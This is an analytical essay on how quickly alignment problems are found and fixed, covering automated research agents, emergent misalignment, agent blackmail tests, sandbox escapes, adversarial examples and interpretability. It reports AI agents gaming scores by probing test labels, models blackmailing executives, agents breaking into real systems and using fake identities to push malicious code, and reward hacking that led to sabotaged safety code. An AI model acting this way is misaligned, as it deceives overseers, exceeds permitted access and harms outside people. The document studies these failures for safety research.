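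A further test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, within random noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the 0.97 method seems not to have had a production trial. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgements too crudely, and they tried only one way of doing so. Five days of rapid progress on small models gave no immediate improvement on a large one, though a single failure doesn't show that such methods can't work on production models.

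The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. An agent also changed its answer to only one test question and checked whether its PGR went up, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours, which would remove most of the benefit of fast feedback.

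The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But searching quickly can inflate a score even when nobody cheats. Suppose many methods are equally good and their measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise. On average, the best of 10 will score 1.5 standard deviations above its true value, the best of 150 about 2.6, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Faster runs allow more trials, which makes it more important to test the winner on something new.

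### Ten alignment failures in August

The main follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested the approach on ten faults that developers want to remove, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

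This time the scoring was harder to exploit. The agents had to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Each method was graded on how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed on each benchmark. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. The agents never saw the test questions, and an AI monitor read their code before it ran. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability didn't count.

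Anthropic reports that after roughly 150 attempts per fault, the best methods had closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also reduced each fault on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they helped in Petri too, a tool in which one model audits another over several turns. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so faster iteration could not have replaced the extra benchmarks.

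The study also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise what they proposed. On average, the agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Because only the agents could iterate, this result is stronger evidence of the value of trial and error than of who has better ideas.

Varied starting points mattered less than they had in April. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not change their final scores, and neither did giving five agents five different ideas. The range of methods they tried narrowed slightly as scores kept rising. Several things had changed since April, including the model and the problems, and the agents now began with a shared survey of earlier research. In a test on excessive agreement, removing that survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. This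 was a single run, but it is consistent with the GPT-2 contest, where quick trials mostly sorted through known ideas.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. In April the researchers had carried a method over from small models. This time Sonnet 5 ran its trials on the large model itself, which removes one of the steps where a result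 can fail to transfer. But the search optimized for Petri scores and the final evaluation also used Petri, so the 65% is weaker evidence of real improvement than the results on unseen benchmarks.

### Gains that depend on size

Nearly all these trials used small models, because nobody can run hundreds of experiments that each take months. How much researchers can learn from them depends on whether an idea is equally useful at every model size.

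An earlier estimate credited better training methods with making language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and could account for a factor of less than 10. Including other papers' estimates for improvements it did not test still left the total under 100.

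Much of the missing progress may appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method needs an amount of computation C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). Suppose the old method's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−α) as computation grows, and the new method's error falls faster, in proportion to C^(−β). Then

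f(C) = k · C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If α is 0.085 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 0.15, so the gain doubles every time computation grows a hundredfold. A small experiment would find the new method better but badly underestimate how much better.

The largest example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In small experiments, it needed 7.9 times less computation than an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the computation typical of notable 2023 models, the reduction from switching from LSTMs to early transformers is a factor of 352. The other change whose benefit depended on size was a new way of dividing computation between model size and training data, which gives a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes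 make up 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which was about 3,360-fold.

The second change replaced a mistaken rule that researchers at OpenAI had published in 2020 for dividing computation between model size and training data. The rule gave too little to data, an error that later work traced partly to the small size of the models the researchers had used. Developers who followed the rule trained inefficient models until a study with larger runs corrected it in 2022.

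Another problem with small experiments was that the improvements overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the combined changes delivered only 7.9. Estimating total progress from the winners of hundreds of separate quick trials will therefore give too high a figure. Karpathy avoided this error by testing all 20 changes together.

These findings are limited because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models of fewer than 30 million weights to vastly larger runs, and the result is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size. They also didn't run experiments on training data. And the transformer did come out ahead in small experiments, though by less than it does at large scale. The greater danger is that an idea that would help a large model looks useless, or even harmful, in a small one. Running each experiment at several small sizes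 may reveal the trend, but it requires more runs per idea.

Some gains instead shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared new optimizers, including Muon, with the standard one. The best made training 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many earlier claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline. Comparing optimizers before training finished also sometimes ranked them in the wrong order.

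In reply, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes this kind of decline to settings that don't suit larger models. With better rules for adjusting the settings to model size, Muon and two related optimizers kept a consistent advantage up to 1.4 billion weights, but the advantage quickly faded without those rules. The dispute is about models far smaller than frontier models. Still, if the reply is right, a good idea from a small experiment can look like a failure in a large one because nobody knows how to scale it up. This might also have happened in the Sonnet 4 test.

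### A task without a ready-made score

In October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta gave agents a problem whose score was much less trustworthy. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), they asked an agent to build a benchmark that would be hard for AI systems but still valid. In each of ten rounds, the agent revised the tasks, other models attempted them, and an AI judge checked the tasks for faults. The judge was necessary because a low score might only mean that a task was broken or impossible.

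Working alone, the agent produced tests on which three models scored 90, 84 and 80 out of 100, so the tests were nearly useless for telling strong models apart. A one-sentence instruction about what to measure helped little. When a person supplied a detailed specification and chose the source material, the scores on one benchmark fell to 43.5, 51.2 and 39.1. A second benchmark improved less. In its test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, the score fell from 90.7 with the short instruction to 84.4 with the detailed one.

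The comparison has a weakness, because there was only one run without human direction and the agent chose its own subject for that run. Ten rounds is also far fewer than 150 or 700. Even so, the agent received feedback after every round but made little progress until someone worked out in detail what a good test would contain.

### When speed paid

| Problem | Length of a run | What the search optimised | Where the gains held |
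|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (autoresearch) | 5 minutes | one score | a somewhat larger model |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | under 2 hours | one score, open to exploitation | fully on mathematics, partly on coding, not on a production model |
| Ten alignment faults | 30 minutes | 3–5 benchmarks together | unseen benchmarks, most audits, models up to 4.7 times as large |
| Alignment faults, one benchmark | 30 minutes | one benchmark | did not generalise |

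Fast trials helped most where the score was clear, each run took little compute and the results transferred. The first two conditions were enough to produce large gains on the score, but how useful those gains were depended on how well they transferred, which varied widely between problems with similar run times. The August study got better transfer than a single benchmark could by scoring each fault with several tests, which required the researchers to know each fault well enough to choose good ones.

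The August figures also give a rough idea of how much the short runs contributed. Five agents shared about 150 attempts, which makes about 30 rounds each. If they used the full 48 hours, each round took about 1.6 hours, including half an hour of training. Other steps already took up most of the cycle for these faults, so even instantaneous training would have saved less than a third of the time. But if each training run had taken a week, the same 30 rounds would have lasted about seven months, making the search far less practical.

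None of these studies varied the length of a run while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by giving identical groups of agents the same problem and withholding each result for an hour, a day or a week. If the delayed agents chose better experiments, they would need fewer trials, and the difference would show how much of the advantage of speed merely replaces careful thought. Researchers would also need to test the final methods on new problems, because a faster group might only have found more ways to exploit the score.

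Such an experiment would still cover only faults that appear in short runs. Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment failures may emerge only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. One remedy they propose is finding cheap, short measurements that predict the outcome of the long runs.

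## How fast particular alignment problems have moved

Chen and colleagues measured how far AI agents could reduce a known fault in 48 hours. A problem's full history also includes the time before anyone noticed the fault, the time spent on wrong explanations, and what happened after the fix. For four problems, the record is good enough to tell when people found, explained and reduced the fault, and whether it came back. In all four, researchers could start with quick, cheap experiments.

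### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow bad thing could make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security hole. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over people. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

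Two comparisons in the same study narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not the cause, and the intention implied by the answers seemed to matter more.

The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed a list of possible results to other researchers, who rated the real ones as highly surprising. Later work reproduced the effect in models with only half a billion weights, small enough for a student to fine-tune on one chip. Someone could probably have found the effect sooner by asking the question, just as bacteriologists could have run Luria and Delbrück's experiment decades earlier.

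Explanations took about four months to appear. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad examples made the pattern more active. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, a model learns in pre-training to write as many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples pushes it towards the kind who would give such answers.

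The same month, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published cleaner test cases. They trained models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Nearly all the answers were coherent, which had not been true of earlier small models with the fault. They also found a single direction in one model's internal activity linked to the misbehaviour. Removing that direction from other misaligned models, trained on different data, suppressed most of their misbehaviour.

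The first remedy came at the same time as the explanations. OpenAI's researchers brought the rate of misaligned responses on their test back to zero by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. This helps a developer who already knows something has gone wrong.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers showed that the effect could arise without anyone choosing bad examples. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training in which cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave elsewhere. In 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for a safety research project. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks worked better.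 The model still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This fits the June explanation, since cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character.

Newer work shows that remedies applied to a finished model can be only partly effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned responses from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the retrained model towards honesty by changing its internal activity as it wrote, adding a direction taken from the original model. Two versions of this method reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, so the better one removed about half of the misalignment. The steered model did better than the original on a separate test of honesty, which suggests that the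 method mostly repaired the quality it targeted.

Researchers still can't fully explain why some questions draw far more bad answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of a model that had learned the narrow task equally well without the broad misbehaviour, but they didn't find a clearly better one. However, a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Within sixteen months, researchers went from being astonished by emergent misalignment to being able to forecast some of its details. Such predictions are one sign of a maturing field, though these concern a fault that researchers create on purpose in models they can examine.

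Emergent misalignment has not so much returned as stayed available. Anyone who fine-tunes a susceptible model on the wrong data can still produce it.

### Harmful actions by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending emails or running programs, over many steps. In May and June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which an agent managed the email of a fictional company. The agent learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time.

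Leike recalls being nervous enough about the direction models were taking earlier that year to write an internal memo. Reinforcement learning had become a much larger part of training, and the first models trained heavily with it lied, cheated on programming tests and deceived people in evaluations. Leike now thinks the memo's concerns have not held up. In the 130 days between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4 on May 22 and Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, the rate of blackmail, the company's best-known alignment failure, fell to essentially zero.

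The overall audit scores also improved. Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than Opus 4 by this measure, and Opus 4.5, released on November 24, was better still. *Alignment is not solved* also puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, so the improvement was not limited to one company. Leike's main lesson is that simple interventions work very well. The team didn't need a theory of why models blackmail people. Leike adds that it would also be fairly easy to train a malicious version of Claude.

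In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real computer systems during a cybersecurity test, and nobody noticed until August.

On July 28, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in their own tests. They were running a common exercise in which an agent has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

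| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares come from conditions unlike ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

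Anthropic had meanwhile found incidents of its own, in which four Claude models gained access to real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic had seen no warning of misconduct this serious in its testing before release, partly because no earlier test combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

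Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within weeks. On July 30 it attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought the internet around them was simulated. It withdrew that account after rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the setting was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no single root cause in training, but it did find that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on.

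Newer models behaved better in two tests. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The other test places models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. This twelvefold reduction was announced 105 days after AISI discovered its incident. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the release of Mythos 5.2 on November 10.

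The reduction probably exaggerates the underlying trend. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier, so part of the improvement is a return to the usual level. Not every release has been an improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored slightly worse than Opus 5 for overall misaligned behaviour, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour.

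Whether the problem returned depends on how broadly it is defined. Blackmail in the 2025 scenario disappeared in about four months, and nobody has reported a relapse. But the near-zero score covered only some forms of harmful action in pursuit of a task, partly because of the length of the runs. Researchers can repeat the blackmail scenario, a short exchange, hundreds of times in a day, while each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Researchers fixed the form of the problem that fast experiments could detect, and later met a form that took much longer to appear.

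### Adversarial examples

The third problem is much older. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. They matter for alignment because they show that a system can perform very well on ordinary tests and still fail on inputs chosen to defeat it.

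The early history looks as fast as that of emergent misalignment. Within a year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the problem arises because networks behave too much like simple linear formulas, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. They had also made networks more robust, though not immune, by training them on altered images.

Other researchers kept revising the explanation. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks rely partly on patterns that people can't see but that help classify ordinary images. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from these useful patterns, which makes it harder to remove without losing accuracy.

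Robustness to adversarial examples is among the cheapest problems in machine learning to study. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, and by 2024 a single chip could train a network to classify them with 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds. Training for robustness takes considerably longer, but many university groups can afford it, and they have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples.

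Progress has nevertheless been slow. The usual measure is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues reached about 45% on CIFAR-10 with an improved form of training on altered images. By the end of 2024, the record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was about 75%. That is a gain of roughly four percentage points a year, and it remains well below the nearly perfect accuracy that networks reach on unaltered images.

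The remaining gap is smaller than it looks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) estimated that even people would classify only about 90% of the altered images correctly, because some of the changes make a picture look like something else. But they projected that training larger networks on more data would approach that level very slowly and require an impractical amount of computing.

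Much of the effort went into defences that didn't work. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven scored well because of a property that made the usual tests fail without making the network robust. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen newer defences they examined, most of which the inventors had tried to test properly.

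In each case, the inventors had run quick experiments and received clear scores. The scores poorly predicted how a defence would fare against a determined opponent, because they measured resistance only to the attacks the inventors had tried. Faster experiments helped people produce defences sooner and could also have helped them test those defences harder, but they could publish without the harder tests. Published results became more trustworthy after researchers agreed on a common set of strong attacks and began to rank defences by how well they resisted it.

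The same difficulty has since appeared in language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it obeys them. Javier Rando and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that these problems are worse than the old one in three respects.

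Attacks are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. With images, researchers agree on how much an attacker may change and what counts as an error. With language models, an attacker may write anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. The problem is also harder to solve, because a defence has to cover an unlimited range of inputs. Ten years of work did not fully secure classifiers even against tiny changes to small pictures. Evaluation is affected most. Automated attacks on language models are often weaker than skilled people, so passing an automated test is weak evidence that a defence works. Companies also change their models without notice, and outsiders then can't repeat earlier results. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

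Later evidence supports their claim about evaluation. In October 2025, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the group adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Developers have still reduced the practical risk. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection. Separate filters on the company's public model, Claude Fable, block most biology research requests and high-risk cybersecurity tasks and pass them to a less capable model. The filters protect against jailbreaks but also block legitimate requests, though this is becoming less common. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests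 than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new filters equally robust. A company can add and tune filters within weeks, but nobody has made the underlying models robust in more than ten years.

### The unit of study in interpretability

Interpretability has the quickest experiments of the four cases, since a researcher can record from a small network almost instantly, as Olah noted. Even so, the field has been slow to settle on what to look at.

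Researchers began with single neurons. According to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, they studied image networks from 2014 to 2020 and found neurons that detected recognisable things. They could also see how neurons worked together. A car detector, for example, checked for wheels below the car's body. But some neurons appeared to have several unrelated jobs. One that Olah's group described in 2020 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

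This problem looked far worse in language models. Anthropic's researchers found that the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. They explained this by superposition, which they described in detail in 2022. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. If so, studying single neurons could not explain the network. Anthropic (2023) concluded in October that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

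Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as hesitation or songs that express discontent. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. By 2025 researchers could trace how features influence one another. When they asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped activate one for Austin.

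Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was encouraged enough in April 2025 to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Forecasts of when a part of alignment will mature are rare. A month earlier, though, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, one interpretability method, after they did worse than simpler tools at detecting harmful requests.

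In 2026 researchers began to return to studying neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation on a task could be traced through about as few neurons as learned features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on the early image networks, argued that the field had misread its original evidence.

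In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. The new version kept the same number of neurons and the same training data, but used improvements that engineers had since made to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

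Cammarata also re-examined the only circuit the early group had published as an example of superposition. The group had thought the network stored information about cars in neurons for dogs and retrieved it later. Cammarata now finds that no later part of the network retrieves it, and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the increase doesn't measure progress. The 90% also depends on how broadly one defines a job and how much weak activity one counts, and Cammarata calls the essay it comes from a working hypothesis.

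Anthropic returned to neurons in November by asking a different question about them. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron active, while Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what an active neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

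The revision is not settled either. Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports Cammarata partly by showing that a model needs few of its neurons at any moment. In the one model measured, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts under study increased prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) then applied the same limit on error to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9% down to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or part of a word) as the smallest. Models might therefore become harder to follow as they grow, even if each neuron has a clear job. That reply appeared on November 28, eighteen days after Goodfire's paper, so the argument is moving quickly.

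Practical results are also modest so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models, including some with emergent misalignment.

If Cammarata is right, a mistaken reading of one circuit and a few neurons influenced the field for more than six years. Slow experiments don't explain the delay, because researchers could have retrained an image network of that size within days in 2020. Better tools contributed to the correction by making it much easier to follow how a neuron develops during training. But somebody also had to doubt a result that nearly everyone, including Cammarata, accepted. Some of the intervening work was still useful,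 since researchers now trace circuits through neurons using methods they first developed for learned features.

### What the fast and slow cases had in common

| Problem | Found | Explained | Reduced | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | June 2025, in part | June and November 2025 | still easy to produce |
| Harmful actions by agents | May 2025 | in part, 2026 | September 2025, and again by November 2026 | in cybersecurity tests, from January 2026 |
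| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | 2014, revised by 2019 | slowly, from 2014 | as jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Unclear neurons in interpretability | by 2020 | 2022, disputed in 2026 | learned features from 2023, neurons again in 2026 | the choice of unit is open again |

Experiment run time doesn't distinguish the problems that moved quickly from those that moved slowly. Adversarial examples remain a problem after a decade of work, though they are among the quickest things in machine learning to study, and recordings from neurons are quicker still. The incidents with Mythos 5 involved the longest runs, yet the rate on Anthropic's sandbox test fell within months.

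The quick successes had other features in common. Researchers could produce the bad behaviour whenever they liked and recognise it when they saw it. They could also try to change it directly by writing new training data, and know within days whether it had become rarer. And nobody was trying to defeat the fix, for example by rewriting a blackmail scenario until the model started blackmailing people again.

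Adversarial examples lack this last advantage. Attackers adapt to each defence, so any fixed test soon becomes a poor proxy for robustness. Interpretability researchers could measure how accurately a list of features reproduced a network's activity, and they steadily improved that number, but they had no score for the question that mattered, which was whether features were a better unit of analysis than neurons.

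Fast experiments seem to have helped a great deal in getting from the discovery of a problem to a first remedy. Researchers found emergent misalignment by accident and had a tested explanation four months later. In that time several groups trained large numbers of altered models, which they could hardly have done if each one had taken a year. They also had sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers had spent years developing. Those tools were useful here even if Cammarata is right that they rest on a mistaken theory of why neurons are hard to read.

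The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. Stopping blackmail in one scenario is a much narrower problem than making a network robust to any input. In 2013, someone could have stopped one particular image from fooling one particular network within a day. Some of the apparent speed of the 2025 cases therefore comes from counting a narrow fix as progress on a broad problem.

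### Why four cases cannot give a rate

The time from discovery to a first substantial remedy was about four months for both emergent misalignment and blackmail, and a year for adversarial examples. This interval predicts little about how long the rest of the work will take. At the end of 2014, adversarial examples had an explanation and a remedy, as emergent misalignment did in June 2025, but most of the difficulty with adversarial examples was still to come. The newer problems are less than two years old, so nobody can know yet whether they will follow the same course.

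The four cases are also a poor sample of alignment problems. They are well known because something striking happened in each, and they make a useful contrast because two moved quickly and two slowly. Few people write histories of problems that researchers solved quietly, and nobody can write about problems that haven't been noticed, such as emergent misalignment before February 2025.

Even a random sample of four would say little. Suppose that none of the four counts as permanently solved. If a share p of all alignment problems reached that state within the period studied, the chance of finding none among four independent cases would be

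(1 − p)⁴

This stays above 5% for any p up to about 0.53, so the result would be compatible with both a field that never solves anything and one that solves half its problems. The four are also not independent, because the same few companies and often the same people worked on them. Olah, for example, contributed to much of the interpretability work.

A better estimate would use a list of problems that someone else compiled before the outcomes were known. Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and known faults, with most major releases. Researchers could take every alignment fault in one year's cards and record how often each appeared in new models one, two and three years later, using both the original test and a fresh one. The original test would show how fast developers fix what they measure, and the fresh one would show how much of the improvement extends beyond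 that test. In 2026, the results of the two kinds of test were very different for harmful actions by agents.

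## Whether ideas or experiments hold alignment back

Alignment researchers disagree about why progress on some of their problems is so slow. Some think the field lacks the right concepts and that faster experiments won't supply them. Others think concepts mostly come from experiments, so running more experiments is the quickest way to get new ideas.

### Research that experiments can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith applies his distinction between normal science and conceptual research to alignment. His examples of empirical alignment research, which people can judge by experiment, include the discovery of emergent misalignment and a study that found penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without stopping it. His examples of conceptual research, where no result shows who was right, include Nick Bostrom's 2014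 case for worrying about alignment, attempts to define an agent mathematically, and early proposals to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on which tests are available, not on how deep the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Two people can therefore agree that most alignment research is empirical and still disagree about whether a shortage of ideas is slowing it down.

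Carlsmith draws the line there because he thinks people judge research well when they have experiments or formal proofs, and much less well when they don't. In alignment, for example, Yudkowsky once complained that effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money or careers) had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, and still couldn't work out who was right. Shorter training runs could have ended that argument only if someone had first found an experiment that both sides accepted as decisive.

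### How much of alignment is conceptual

Nobody has measured whether ideas or experiments hold alignment back. Carlsmith has met researchers who think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He assumes that building superintelligence safely will take a good deal more conceptual work, for instance on overall strategy and on how to argue that a system is safe enough to use. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers will mostly take more of the experimental work people already do.

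That may sound circular, since the AI would have to do conceptual research too. Carlsmith answers that engineers needn't do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. The analogy is imperfect, because people can test an AI's physics in a laboratory but can't test its ideas about superintelligence that way. But experiments might make people better judges of such ideas. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measuring whether people find more of them with an AI's help, or having a model forecast events that happened after its training data ends. These tests have right answers, so fast experiments could speed up conceptual work indirectly. How much they help depends on whether skill at finding planted mistakes carries over to mistakes that nobody planted.

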